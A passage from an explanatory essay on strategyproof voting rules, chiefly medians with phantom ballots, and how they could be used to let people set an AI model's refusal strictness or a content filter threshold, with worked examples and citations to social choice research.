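Groups of three or more together guarantee the plain median. The regulator alone guarantees either 50 or their own ballot, whichever is lower. The result is the higher of these two guarantees. The ballots are again 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, so the median is 30, but the result now depends on which of them is the regulator's:

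| Regulator's ballot | What the regulator guarantees | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 50 | 50 |

A regulator who wants 70 can keep strictness at 50 but can't raise it to 70 without help from two other voters. A regulator who wants 10 can't loosen the model alone. If the median were 20 and the regulator's ballot were 40, strictness would fall only to 40, because the regulator accepts no further loosening. Exaggerating doesn't help the regulator, because reporting 100 instead of 70 still gives 50.

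Giving the regulator extra votes would instead help it to tighten as well as to prevent loosening. If its ballot of 70 counted three times, the ballots would be 10, 20, 30, 70, 70, 70 and 90, and the plain median would be 70. The max-min form can separate the power to tighten from the power to prevent loosening. It also includes dictatorship as an extreme case, in which every group that contains one particular person has a fixed value of 100 and every other group has 0.

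The drawback is that every group of voters needs its own fixed value. Five voters form 32 groups, counting the empty one, and thirty form more than a billion. For any given set of ballots, however, only a few groups matter. Jennings and colleagues show that the result is still the median of the ballots and *n* + 1 fixed values, but these values now depend on which voters cast the highest ballots. They are the values for the empty group, the voter with the highest ballot, the two voters with the highest ballots, and so on. If the regulator votes for 70, the values are 0, 0, 50, 100, 100 and 100, because the two highest voters include the regulator. Their median with the five ballots is 50. If the regulator votes for 20, the two highest voters have no special power, so the values are 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 and 100, and the median is 30.

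Moulin proved his theorem for anonymous rules and his general theorem separately. In *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, Weymark (2011) derived the anonymous theorem from the general one. He also showed that both hold on any set of at least two numbers, so they apply to a filter with four positions as well as to a continuous scale.

### Could a rule use more than people's peaks?

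Everything so far assumes that a rule uses only peaks, which looks like a serious restriction. A developer could also ask whether people would prefer a model that is much too strict or much too lax, and one might hope that some strategyproof rule makes good use of the answers.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, give an example of such a rule, in which only the two ends of the scale can win. Everyone says which end they prefer, the majority decides, and ties go to 0. With two options, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. But the result doesn't depend only on peaks. Suppose the voters at 10 and 20 prefer 0, and those at 70 and 90 prefer 100. The voter at 30 then decides the outcome, and single-peaked preferences allow that voter to prefer either end. Someone at 30 who worries mostly about misuse may prefer 100, while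 someone else with the same peak prefers 0.

The rule in this example skips all the values between 0 and 100. Weymark proves that, with single-peaked preferences, a strategyproof rule is peaks-only if and only if its possible results have no such gaps, meaning that if two values can win, every available value between them can win too.

If there is a gap in the possible results, a strategyproof rule cannot be peaks-only. Suppose 20 and 50 can win but nothing between them can, and everyone's peak is 30. If everyone prefers 20 to 50, a strategyproof rule must give 20, since it always picks the best possible result when all voters agree on what that is. If everyone prefers 50 to 20, it must give 50. The peaks are the same in both cases but the results differ. Weymark uses an earlier theorem of his to show the converse, that a strategyproof rule with no gaps is peaks-only. Part of the explanation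 is that without gaps, a person's peak determines which possible result they like best. That result is the peak itself or, if the peak is out of range, the nearest end of the range.

If every value on the scale can win, any strategyproof rule is peaks-only, so we don't need to assume this separately. If the rule is also anonymous, it is a median with *n* − 1 phantoms. According to Massó and Moreno de Barreda, Stephen Ching showed in 1997 that Moulin's theorem also holds if the peaks-only condition is replaced with *continuity*, which means roughly that a small change in someone's preferences never makes the result jump. The choice between 0 and 100 is not continuous, because a slight change in the preferences of the voter at 30 can move the result from one end to the other.

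A developer can use a more detailed questionnaire to ask people how strongly they feel, but if every value can win and the rule is strategyproof, those answers can't affect the result. This is a drawback when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else.

### If people care only about distance

The theorem allows very lopsided preferences. Someone with a peak of 30 may prefer 90 to 29, and a strategyproof rule must give even that person no reason to lie. Massó and Moreno de Barreda ask what happens if preferences are *symmetric*, meaning that people always prefer the value closer to their peak. Fewer kinds of voters could then be tempted to lie, so more rules might be strategyproof.

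They find only one additional kind of truthful rule. It starts with a generalized median, or its non-anonymous form, and excludes one or more intervals of the scale from the possible results. If the median falls inside one of these gaps, the result moves to the nearer end. No phantom may lie inside a gap, and if the median is exactly halfway across, the rule must break the tie so that raising a ballot never lowers the result.

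A developer might want such a rule if people can prefer any level of strictness but the product offers only a few. Suppose it supports only 0, 20, 50 and 100. The median of the five ballots is 30, so the developer rounds it to 20. If the voter at 30 cares only about how far the result is from 30, they have no reason to lie. Reporting 40 would make the median 40 and the rounded result 50, which is further from 30 than 20 is.

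If the voter at 30 minds a lax model more than a strict one, they may prefer 50 to 20, and then they can gain by lying. Rounding the median is safe only if the developer is confident that people care equally about errors in both directions. That assumption seems risky for refusals, where being too strict and being too lax cause quite different kinds of harm. It is safer to ask people which of the four levels they like best and take the median of those answers, because the voter at 30 can then vote for 50 without lying.

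If the rule must also be efficient over the whole scale, assuming symmetric preferences adds no rules to Moulin's list. When everyone has the same peak, an efficient rule must choose it, so its possible outcomes can have no gaps. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that the remaining anonymous rules are again medians with *n* − 1 phantoms.

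## What does each placement of the phantoms do to an AI setting?

The phantoms determine how much agreement it takes to move a setting. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2016) show this with a procedure in which a committee goes through the possible values in order and stops at the first one that gets enough votes. For refusal strictness, the chair could start at 0 and move up, asking at each value who wants to stop. Honest voters say yes once the value reaches their peak. With five voters and four phantoms, stopping takes five votes minus one for each phantom at or below the current value.

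Gershkov and colleagues prove that honest voting is an equilibrium of this procedure if the required number of votes never rises from one step to the next. By varying that number, a designer can reproduce every anonymous, strategyproof rule that respects unanimous votes. The table shows seven phantom placements for voters at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90.

| Phantoms | Votes it takes to stop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
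| 0, 0, 100, 100 (plain median) | 3 | 30 |
| 0, 100, 100, 100 | 4 | 70 |
| 100, 100, 100, 100 | 5 | 90 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | 5 below 50, then 1 | 50 |
| 0, 50, 50, 100 | 4 below 50, then 2 | 50 |
| 0, 50, 100, 100 | 4 below 50, then 3 | 50 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 (linear median) | 5 below 20, then 4; 3 from 40, 2 from 60, 1 from 80 | 40 |

Under the linear median, three voters want to stop at 30, but stopping there takes four votes. At 40, three votes are enough.

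Some laws already set numbers in a similar way. According to Gershkov and colleagues, Nebraska's legislature could raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by a simple majority. Larger increases of up to 5% required a three-quarters majority, and anything above that required a referendum. They also cite Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), who found that step-by-step voting requiring more than a simple majority best explained the decisions of interest-rate committees at several major central banks.

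A developer whose model's strictness is set at 50 could copy the Nebraska design with phantoms at 25, 50, 50 and 75. Four of the five voters would then be needed to move strictness as far as 25 or 75, and all five to move it further.

### Making loosening harder than tightening

A developer that worries more about misuse than about needless refusals may want loosening to be harder than tightening. Placing one phantom at 0 and three at 100 does this. Strictness can then be set at or below a given value only if at least four of the five voters choose that value or lower, so any two voters can keep it higher. Here the voters at 70 and 90 keep the result at 70, although the other three wanted 30 or less.

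This rule disadvantages people whose requests the model refuses. Suppose strictness is the percentage of borderline questions about drug doses that the model doesn't answer. The plain median would leave 30 in every 100 unanswered, and this rule leaves 70. Some of the extra 40 may come from people planning harm, but others may come from nurses or carers with good reasons to ask. The rule doesn't take the balance between these two effects into account. A developer who chooses it is assuming that a mistaken refusal matters less than a mistaken answer, and would need evidence that this is true for the particular class of requests.

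People who want a looser model also need more than a majority. In a large electorate with an 80% requirement, just over 20% of voters can prevent loosening, and they can also make the model stricter. If the model is now at 50, the two strict voters in the example raise the setting to 70.

A developer that only wants to protect the current level can use phantoms at 0, 50, 100 and 100 instead. Loosening below 50 still takes four votes, but tightening above 50 takes an ordinary majority of three. For the five voters, the setting stays at 50.

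This milder rule can still raise strictness over time if the developer moves the middle phantom to the new setting after each vote. Suppose an incident alarms the voter at 30, who now wants 60. Three voters then want at least 60, so the setting rises to 60. If that voter later returns to 30, the ballots are the same as before the incident, but the setting stays at 60 because only three voters want to loosen it. The developer could prevent this by keeping the phantom at 50.

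### Keeping the current setting

With all four phantoms at 50, the setting moves only if everyone wants to move it in the same direction. De, Panda and Pramanik (2026) call this a *target rule* in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*. The rule picks the target, here 50, if it lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise picks the peak nearest to it. If the peaks were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 45, the result would be 45. Putting all four phantoms at 100 also gives a target rule, but no peak is above the target, so the strictest voter always decides.

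One argument for target rules is that when one voter changes their mind, the other voters all gain, all lose or see no change. The plain median lacks this property. If the voter at 30 changes to 60, the median rises from 30 to 60, which helps the voters at 70 and 90 and hurts those at 10 and 20. Under a target rule, the result differs from 50 only when all the peaks are on one side of 50, and then the other voters agree on which direction is better. According to De and colleagues, William Thomson proved in 1993 that target rules are the only efficient rules with this property. *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences* (Klaus and Protopapas, 2020) extends the analysis to rules that may pick a set of values.

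Target rules also offer protection when some people don't care about the result. Medians with phantoms resist organised groups if every member has a peak, but someone without one can misreport to help a friend and be no worse off. Suppose the voter at 30 has no preference and typed 30 at random. If they report 70 instead to please the voter at 70, the plain median moves from 30 to 70. With all phantoms at 50, the result would stay at 50. De and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters, target rules are the only ones under which every value can be chosen and no pair can gain in this way. (Their version adds a default value for when nobody cares.) This could be relevant to technical settings such as filter thresholds, on which many people may have no opinion.

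A target rule gets these advantages by hardly ever responding to the vote. With a million voters, one vote for 49 and one for 51 are enough to keep the setting at 50, however everyone else votes. With five voters, phantoms at 0, 50, 50 and 100 are a more practical way to favour the status quo, because any four voters who agree on a direction can move the setting that way.

### Floors and ceilings

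Under all the rules in the table, any value can win if everyone votes for it. A developer that wants to exclude some values needs the full set of *n* + 1 phantoms, which is six for five voters. *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* (Arribillaga and Massó, 2014) notes that the possible results then run exactly from the lowest phantom to the highest.

A designer can add a floor to any phantom-voter rule by raising every phantom below the floor up to it, and a ceiling by lowering every phantom above the ceiling down to it. The new rule gives the same result as the old one when that result is within the limits, and otherwise gives the nearest limit.

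For example, the rule that requires four votes to loosen the setting has six phantoms at 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 and 100. A ceiling of 60 changes them to 0, 0, 60, 60, 60 and 60, and the result falls from 70 to 60. Adding a floor of 35 to the linear median moves its two lowest phantoms to 35 but leaves the result at 40, which is already above the floor.

A floor of 35 makes the result inefficient only when every voter wants less than 35, because any voter who wants 35 or more would be worse off with a lower result. A large electorate will nearly always include such a voter.

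The more common drawback is that a floor overrules a majority, as in the example, where it raises the plain median from 30 to 35. Whether that is justified depends partly on who can vote, because a floor may protect people who can't vote but whom a looser model would endanger.

### Proportional results

If 100 people want to spend a whole budget on one project and 99 want to spend it all on another, the plain median gives everything to the first. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019), Freeman, Pennock and colleagues look for truthful rules that would divide the money more fairly. They call a rule *proportional* if each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters whenever each voter wants to fund only one project. For a single setting, this means that if everyone votes 0 or 100, the result is the percentage who vote 100.

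The linear median gives a proportional result when everyone votes at an extreme. If two of five voters choose 100 and the rest choose 0, it gives 40. Freeman and colleagues prove that for two projects it is the only proportional rule that is also anonymous, continuous and strategyproof. The proof is short because proportionality determines the results when everyone votes at an extreme, and those results are the phantoms.

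Jennings and colleagues show that the anonymity and continuity conditions are unnecessary. Even if a strategyproof rule could treat voters differently, its results when every voter picks one of the two extremes would determine it completely, and a proportional rule decides those cases by counting the voters at each extreme.

Proportionality is a weak guarantee because it applies only when everyone votes at an extreme. Suppose three voters want 10 and two want 20. The linear median gives 20, the minority's favourite, because a strictness of 20 needs the support of only 20% of voters. If three want 40 and two want 50, it gives 40, the majority's favourite. Neither result is a compromise weighted by the size of the groups.

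What the number measures also matters. If strictness is the percentage of borderline questions that the model refuses, a result of 40 means that the 40% who want to refuse everything get their way on 40% of the questions, which seems like a reasonable kind of fairness. If strictness is an internal score, 40 needn't correspond to a share of anything.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026) finds a similar problem in systems that rank items, such as possible answers from a language model, by a weighted sum of their features. Suppose 60% of people prefer one set of weights and 40% prefer exactly the opposite. Averaging the weights produces the majority's ranking, so the system never agrees with the minority. The paper proposes treating each set of weights as an arrow and averaging the arrows' directions instead. If the features follow a suitably symmetric distribution,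 the system then agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons and with the minority on 40%.

In three real datasets, people's weights were similar enough that all the tested methods easily met this standard. The methods differed clearly only after the researchers selected more divided groups from the data. Their work doesn't address strategic voting, but it shows that a fair compromise in one unit can be very one-sided in another.

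### How the unit of measurement changes the result

Suppose a dial sets refusal strictness, and at position *s* the model refuses *s*²/100 percent of borderline requests. At position 30, it refuses 9%. The developer could ask people to vote on a dial position or on a refusal rate. A higher position always means a higher rate, so anyone with single-peaked preferences on one scale also has them on the other. The five voters want the same behaviour whichever scale they vote on.

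| | Vote on dial positions | Vote on refusal rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peaks | 10, 20, 30, 70, 90 | 1%, 4%, 9%, 49%, 81% |
| Linear median | 40 | 40%, or dial position 63 |
| Plain median | 30 | 9%, or dial position 30 |

The linear median makes the model refuse 16% of borderline requests if people vote on dial positions and 40% if they vote on refusal rates, even though their preferences are the same. The results differ because phantoms that are evenly spaced on one scale are unevenly spaced on the other. Refusal rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% correspond to dial positions of about 45, 63, 77 and 89.

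A designer could stretch the scale in other ways to put the four phantoms almost anywhere and get any result from 10 to 90. Whoever chooses the unit for a linear median therefore has as much power over this vote as someone who chooses the phantoms directly, and others are less likely to notice.

Jennings and colleagues prove which rules avoid the problem. They call a rule *ordinal* if stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which option wins, as long as the values stay in order and still fill the whole scale. On a continuous scale, a strategyproof rule that doesn't ignore the voters is ordinal if and only if all its phantoms are at the two ends. An anonymous rule of this kind picks the ballot with a fixed rank, such as the third or fourth lowest. The plain median and the supermajority rule that gives 70 are both ordinal, but the linear median is not.

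One direction of the proof is easy, because stretching the scale keeps the ballots in order and leaves the phantoms at the ends, so the same ballot wins. The linear median, which has a phantom at 40, illustrates the other direction. If three voters report 20 and two report 30, the result is 30. If the scale is then stretched so that 30 becomes 60 and 20 stays the same, the ballots are 20, 20, 20, 60 and 60, and the result is 40. That is between 20 and 30 on the old scale, so a different option has won. A similar example works for any rule with a phantom inside the scale.

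The theorem treats a phantom as a fixed number, so it overstates the problem with rules that favour the status quo. A developer can define a phantom as the model's current behaviour. If that behaviour is measured as a refusal rate of 25% instead of a dial position of 50, the phantom also moves from 50 to 25%, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the result.

The dependence on units matters most for settings that have no natural unit. A content filter may give each text a score and block those above a threshold. Squaring the scores, or converting probabilities into odds, leaves the texts in the same order, so the developer can still build the same filters. But the linear median may select a different one, and it's hard to say which version of the score has the right spacing. The percentage of texts that the filter blocks is easier to interpret, although it depends on what people send.

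Under the linear median, the choice of scale can change the limit on accepted risk by a factor of 100. Suppose five voters would accept a probability of serious harm of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. On an ordinary probability scale from 0 to 1, the linear median's four phantoms are at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These are all above the highest ballot, so the most risk-tolerant voter sets the limit at 1 in 10. On a scale that runs in powers of ten from 1 in a million to certainty, the linear median gives 1 in 1,000. The plain median gives 1 in 1,000 on both scales.

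The result also depends on the ends of the scale. Moving the lowest phantoms to give the linear median a floor of 35 did not change the refusal setting of 40. A developer might instead offer people a scale from 35 to 100 and space the phantoms evenly across it, at 48, 61, 74 and 87. Both versions rule out settings below 35, but the second gives 61 instead of 40.

Jennings and colleagues point out that their condition doesn't constrain the rule on a scale with a finite number of steps, because such a scale can't be stretched onto itself. But the designer still has to decide how many steps there are. In the earlier vote on Google's four filter positions, "block some" had 55% support and needed 50%. If the company splits "block few" into a weaker and a stronger version, even spacing over the five positions puts the thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. "Block some" now needs 60% and fails, so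 the stronger version of "block few" wins, although support for "block some" hasn't changed. Under the plain median, "block some" would win in both cases.

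## Where should the phantoms go to serve people best?

One way to choose among phantom placements is to minimize people's total loss. The best placement then depends on how quickly a person's loss grows as the result moves away from their peak. Ballots record only peaks, so the designer has to assume this rate. The table shows how much the assumption matters for the five voters with peaks at 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90.

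| Result | Total distance from the peaks | Total squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 (plain median) | 130 | 5,700 |
| 40 (linear median) | 140 | 4,800 |
| 44 (average) | 144 | 4,720 |

### If every point of distance costs the same

Suppose each person loses the same amount for every point between the result and their peak. Moving the result away from 30 in either direction takes it further from at least three voters and closer to at most two, so the total loss rises. The same holds for any odd number of ballots, so the plain median gives the smallest total loss. With an even number, every value between the two middle ballots does equally well, and the tie-breaking phantom can go anywhere. A designer who measures loss this way doesn't need to forecast how people will vote.

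The answer changes if errors in one direction are worse. Suppose each point of excessive laxity harms a person three times as much as a point of excessive strictness. The total loss is then 330 at a setting of 30 but only 210 at 70, which is the minimum. With five voters, the fourth-lowest ballot is always best if laxity is between 1.5 and 4 times as harmful as strictness. The rule that requires four votes to loosen the setting selects that ballot, so a developer who adopts this rule should be ready to defend a ratio in that range.

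Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, considers votes on several settings at once, where each person's loss is the straight-line distance between the result and their favourite combination. Taking the median of each setting separately doesn't always minimise the total loss. But with at least three voters, the total is never more than about 55% above the minimum, and no other anonymous, strategyproof rule has a better worst case.

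### If large errors are disproportionately bad

Perhaps people hardly notice a small deviation from their peak but suffer badly from a large one. A simple model squares the distance, so a result 20 points away is four times as bad as one 10 points away. The average peak then minimises the total loss. For the five voters, the total at any setting *x* is 4,720 + 5(*x* − 44)².

Averaging rewards exaggeration, however, and Jennings and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond squared loss. If loss grows as any power of distance above 1, only one anonymous rule always minimises the total, and it isn't strategyproof. A strategyproof rule must therefore produce more than the minimum loss on some sets of ballots. The designer can only try to choose a rule for which those sets are unlikely, which requires forecasting how people will vote.

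Jennings and colleagues find the best placement by adjusting each phantom separately. Suppose there are five voters, and the second-lowest of the four phantoms is at *x*. Moving this phantom slightly changes the result only if exactly two peaks are above *x* and three are below. Let *A* be the expected distance from *x* of a voter above it, and *B* the expected distance from *x* of a voter below it. If the phantom rises by a tiny amount *d*, the squared loss of each of the three lower voters grows by about 2*Bd* on average, and that of each of the two upper voters shrinks by about 2*Ad*. The phantom is best placed when these effects cancel out, which happens when 3*B* = 2*A*.

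With *k* of *n* voters above *x*, the condition is (*n* − *k*)*B* = *kA*. Solving for the share of voters above *x* gives the grading curve:

*G*(*x*) = *k*/*n* = 1 / (1 + *A*/*B*).

This assumes that voters' peaks are independent draws from the forecast. In effect, each phantom is an estimate of the average peak. If two of five voters are above *x*, and voters on each side are as far from *x* as the forecast predicts, the expected average of all five is *x*.

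Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the designer thinks every peak is equally likely. Peaks above *x* are on average (1 − *x*)/2 away from it, and peaks below *x* are on average *x*/2 away. The formula then gives *G*(*x*) = *x*, which is the linear median.

Now suppose the designer expects most people to be permissive, with a density of 2(1 − *t*) at peak *t*. Three-quarters of people then have peaks in the lower half of the scale. In this case *A* = (1 − *x*)/3 and *B* = *x*(3 − *x*)/(3(2 − *x*)), so

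*G*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2.

On the 0–100 scale, the phantoms for five voters move from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to about 14, 30, 48 and 69. Any strictness above 30 now needs the support of at least 40.5% of voters. Only 40% want more than 30, so the result is 30 instead of 40.

With this forecast, the five voters' total squared loss rises from 4,800 to 5,700. Their peaks average 44, while the forecast's average is 33. The rule is best on average over many votes by a public that fits the forecast, but it can be a poor choice for a particular group.

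The formula doesn't work for every forecast. Suppose the designer expects 80% of people to be close to 50 and 10% to be close to each end. Then *G* falls from about 90% just below 50 to about 10% just above it. This isn't a usable grading curve, because a higher setting can't require less support than a lower one. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi's *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money* (2013) identifies a broad family of forecasts without this problem, including uniform and bell-shaped ones.

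If the forecast is uniform, the phantoms move towards the middle of the scale as large errors become more important:

| How loss grows | Phantoms | Result for the five voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With distance | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 30 |
| With its square | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 40 |
| With its cube | 33, 45, 55, 67 | 45 |
| With ever higher powers, in the limit | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |

The last row is a target rule, so a designer who cares only about avoiding large errors would hardly let the vote matter.

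### If there is no good forecast

A designer with no idea how people will vote can instead try to limit the damage in the worst case. Jennings and colleagues show that the linear median also minimises the largest total squared loss that any set of ballots can cause. With five voters, its worst case is three at one end of the scale and two at the other. If three want 0 and two want 100, the linear median gives 40, with a total squared loss of 12,000. No rule could do better on those ballots, because 40 is their average. The plain median gives 0, with a total squared loss of 20,000.

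Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, study how far a truthful rule's result can be from the average peak in a very large population. On a scale from 0 to 1, the worst-case squared error is 1/4 for the plain median and 1/16 for evenly spaced phantoms. On the refusal scale, the median can therefore be off by 50 points and evenly spaced phantoms by 25.

No truthful rule that always stays within the range of the ballots can guarantee an error below 25 points. To see why, let *g* be the share of voters needed for a setting of 50.

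- If *g* is at most one half, suppose that this share of people want 50 and everyone else wants 0. The result is 50, but the average is at most 25.
- If *g* is more than one half, suppose that just under this share want 100 and everyone else wants 50. The result is still 50, but the average is about 75 or more.

Strategic averaging has the same result as the linear median, and its 21-point limit applies only when the honest average is 50. If half the population wants 0 and half wants 50, the honest average is 25 and the gap is 25 points.

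Several other placements also keep the error within 25 points, but the curve for a permissive public does not. If 57% of people want 100 and the rest want 45, that curve gives about 45, although the average is about 76. Its largest possible error is about 32 points, so the designer accepts a larger worst-case error to do better if the forecast is right.

Worst cases like these are rather contrived. Caragiannis and colleagues also compare the two rules when opinion follows a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. Evenly spaced phantoms are more accurate for most combinations of average and spread, and their advantage is greatest when opinion is widely spread.

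A good forecast is still valuable. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, 2020) studies truthful ways to estimate an average when people pick from a list of answers instead of giving a number. In the paper's experiments, knowing the distribution of people's values in advance gave a significant advantage. This finding could matter for a content filter with only four positions.

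### Running the best rule as a series of votes

Gershkov and colleagues arrive at the same formula for a choice among a fixed list of options. When the German parliament chose a capital in 1991, for example, 658 members voted on four options. There are 47,698,420 ways to distribute 657 phantoms among them, and each is a different strategyproof rule. The formula gives the best of these rules without the need to compare them all.

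The best rule can also run as a series of yes-or-no votes, with the thresholds taken from *G*. Suppose a committee starts at 0 and votes on whether to raise strictness by another 10 points, stopping at the first failure:

| Proposed strictness | Voters in favour | Votes needed, uniform forecast | Votes needed, permissive forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
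| 40 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 50 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The committee stops at 40 under the uniform forecast and at 30 under the permissive one.

These thresholds also avoid a problem with evenly spaced ones, which made "block some" lose the vote on Google's filter when "block few" was split in two. Gershkov and colleagues derive each threshold from the people who are indifferent between two neighbouring options, not from the number of options. If the split only divides the people who would have chosen "block few", the threshold for "block some" stays at 50% and "block some" still wins.

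*Optimal Voting Mechanisms on Generalized Single-Peaked Domains* (Rachidi, 2025) extends the analysis to options that don't lie on a single line. The best rules again consist of yes-or-no votes with varying majority requirements.

If the peaks of a large electorate match the forecast, the best rule gives a result very close to their average. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov and colleagues show that a single fixed threshold is then enough, because the designer knows what share of peaks will fall on each side of that average. For choices that depend on voters' incomes, they suggest a majority of about two-thirds in countries with the inequality typical of Western democracies.

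This is of limited use, because a developer who already knows the distribution of opinion can calculate the average without a vote. A vote is more informative when the developer is unsure what the public thinks, but then voters' peaks are correlated from the developer's point of view, since one strict ballot makes it more likely that others will be strict too. Gershkov and colleagues show that a fixed threshold then falls short of the best result even in a very large electorate.

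For example, suppose the public is either permissive, with the density used earlier, or equally strict, with the mirror image of that density. The table gives the results in a very large electorate:

| Rule | Permissive public (average 33) | Strict public (average 67) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain median | 29 | 71 |
| Linear median | 38 | 62 |
| Best curve for a permissive public | 33 | 56 |
| Curve that allows for both | 33 | 67 |

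The last rule requires 44% support for a strictness of 33 and 56% for a strictness of 67. Those are the shares of people above the average in the two publics, so the rule gives the average in both, which no fixed threshold can do. The curve for a permissive public is 11 points too low if the public turns out to be strict.

### Placing phantoms at a machine's prediction

A developer could have a model predict the best value, rather than a whole distribution, and place phantoms there. The rule stays strategyproof if the prediction is fixed before the vote and doesn't depend on the voters' ballots, past or present. Research on "learning-augmented" algorithms evaluates such designs by their performance when the prediction is right and their worst-case performance when it is wrong.

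If loss equals distance, the plain median is already optimal for a single setting, so a prediction can't improve on it. If loss equals squared distance, the ideal prediction for the five voters is their average, 44. The developer can trust the prediction fully and put all four phantoms at the predicted value, or trust it halfway and put two there, one at 0 and one at 100.

| Prediction | Result with full trust | Total squared loss | Result with half trust | Total squared loss |
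| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 | 44 | 4,720 | 44 | 4,720 |
| 0 | 10 | 10,500 | 20 | 7,600 |
| 100 | 90 | 15,300 | 70 | 8,100 |

The linear median has a total loss of 4,800 without using any prediction. For these voters, a perfect prediction lowers that loss by only 80, while a terrible one raises it by thousands. Other electorates would gain more. If half of a large public wants 0 and half wants 50, the linear median gives 50, and a correct prediction of 25 would halve the total squared loss.

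Half trust limits the damage because at least two of the five ballots are always at or above the result, and at least two are at or below it. However bad the prediction, the total squared loss can't exceed 2.5 times the minimum. The worst case occurs when two voters' peaks are exactly at the result and the other three share a different peak. For example, if two voters want 100, three want 0 and the prediction is 100, the result is 100 and the total loss is 30,000, compared with a minimum of 12,000.

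Under full trust, only one ballot is certain to be on each side, so the loss can be five times the minimum. With a million voters, it can be a million times the minimum, because a prediction of 100 can win with only one voter at 100. Half trust keeps the loss to about four times the minimum with the same number of voters. I would therefore be wary of full trust unless the prediction has a long record of success on similar votes.

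### Are the ballots preferences or evidence?

So far, each ballot has stated a preference, such as how strict the model should be. But a developer may instead ask people to estimate a fact, with a question like "What percentage of these questions come from people planning harm?" That has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it. Both kinds of question could produce the ballots 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90, but they need different rules for combining the ballots.

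If the ballots are preferences, a result of 40 is a real loss for a voter who said 90, and the designer has to weigh that loss against everyone else's. If they are estimates, that voter may be wrong. The aim is then to get close to the truth, not to satisfy the voters, so it makes sense to give more weight to people who have been accurate before, and anonymity is much less important.

The average is often a good way to combine estimates. Caragiannis and colleagues note that when the numbers follow a bell curve, the median's mean squared error is about 1.57 times the average's, so it would take roughly 157 judges under the median to match 100 under the average. The median is safer if some judges are careless or have a stake in the result. Gershkov and colleagues quote a 1907 letter to *Nature* in which the statistician Francis Galton recommended the middle estimate for juries that assess damages,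 because averaging gives "cranks" influence in proportion to their crankiness.

The proof that people do best by reporting honestly under a median doesn't automatically apply to judges. It assumes that people want the result to be close to a fixed peak, and Caragiannis and colleagues make the same assumption about the people who supply their data. But a judge who cares about the truth may have no fixed peak. For example, a judge who estimates 30 could well want a higher result after learning that four equally competent judges said 70.

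How a vote is run can matter when people's values depend on what others know. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2022) show in *Voting with Interdependent Values* that procedures with identical results when everyone knows their own preferences can then produce very different ones. In a series of open votes, for instance, people can learn from earlier rounds, which they can't do in a single sealed ballot.

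Phantoms also need a different justification when the vote is an estimate. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, occupants vote on a building's temperature, and phantoms might represent society's interest in saving energy. In an estimate, phantoms are only a statistical tool, which the developer can defend by showing that they reduce errors. They can even help when everyone is honest. In 1950, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann found the estimate of a population average with the smallest worst-case squared error. It is the average of all the real ballots plus extra ballots at the middle of the scale, equal in number to the square root of the number of real ballots. If 100 honest judges give an average of 80, adding ten ballots at 50 lowers the estimate to about 77.

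Many questions about AI settings mix preferences with estimates. How often someone wants a model to refuse questions about drug doses depends partly on how often they think the answers lead to harm. A developer could separate the two by first estimating the harm from tests and expert judgments, then publishing the estimate and holding a median vote on how strict the model should be.

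## Who would choose the phantoms?

A forecast of opinion or a view about harm can justify one placement of the phantoms over another, but someone has to adopt that forecast or view before the vote. How much power this gives them depends on what happens to the phantoms as the electorate grows.

### Half the ballots in the count

A grading curve that stays the same for every size of electorate is equivalent to having nearly as many phantoms as voters. Suppose 1,000 voters have their peak at each of 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90. There are then 4,999 phantoms and 5,000 real ballots, and the designer can still obtain any result from 10 to 90 by choosing where to place the phantoms. Adding voters doesn't reduce the phantoms' influence, because each new voter adds another phantom.

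If the number of phantoms stays fixed, their influence shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows. With five phantoms and the same 5,000 voters, the result is 30 wherever the phantoms are placed. With 999 phantoms and a million voters, the result always lies between the 499,501st and the 500,500th lowest ballots. Those two ballots are usually close together, unless opinion splits evenly and leaves a gap in the middle. A designer who caps the number of phantoms has therefore more or less chosen the plain median for any large vote. With a cap, two groups that each get the same result may also get a different one when they merge.

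Phantoms make up half the ballots but don't always have half the influence, because phantoms at opposite ends of the scale cancel out. Under the plain median, all of them cancel. Under a rule that requires 80% support to loosen a model, a million voters are joined by about 200,000 phantoms at 0 and 800,000 at 100. After cancelling, 600,000 remain at 100, so the designer's choice of rule has the same effect as adding 600,000 voters who all want maximum strictness. The linear median pulls towards the centre instead. At a strictness of 30, about 400,000 more phantoms lie above than below, while at 50 the two sides balance.

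### Candidates for the job

The developer is the obvious candidate. It already sets most of these numbers, knows the most about what its model does at each value, and can revise a curve quickly when testing reveals something new. But it also has money at stake, and a company losing customers to a laxer competitor has a reason to place its phantoms low.

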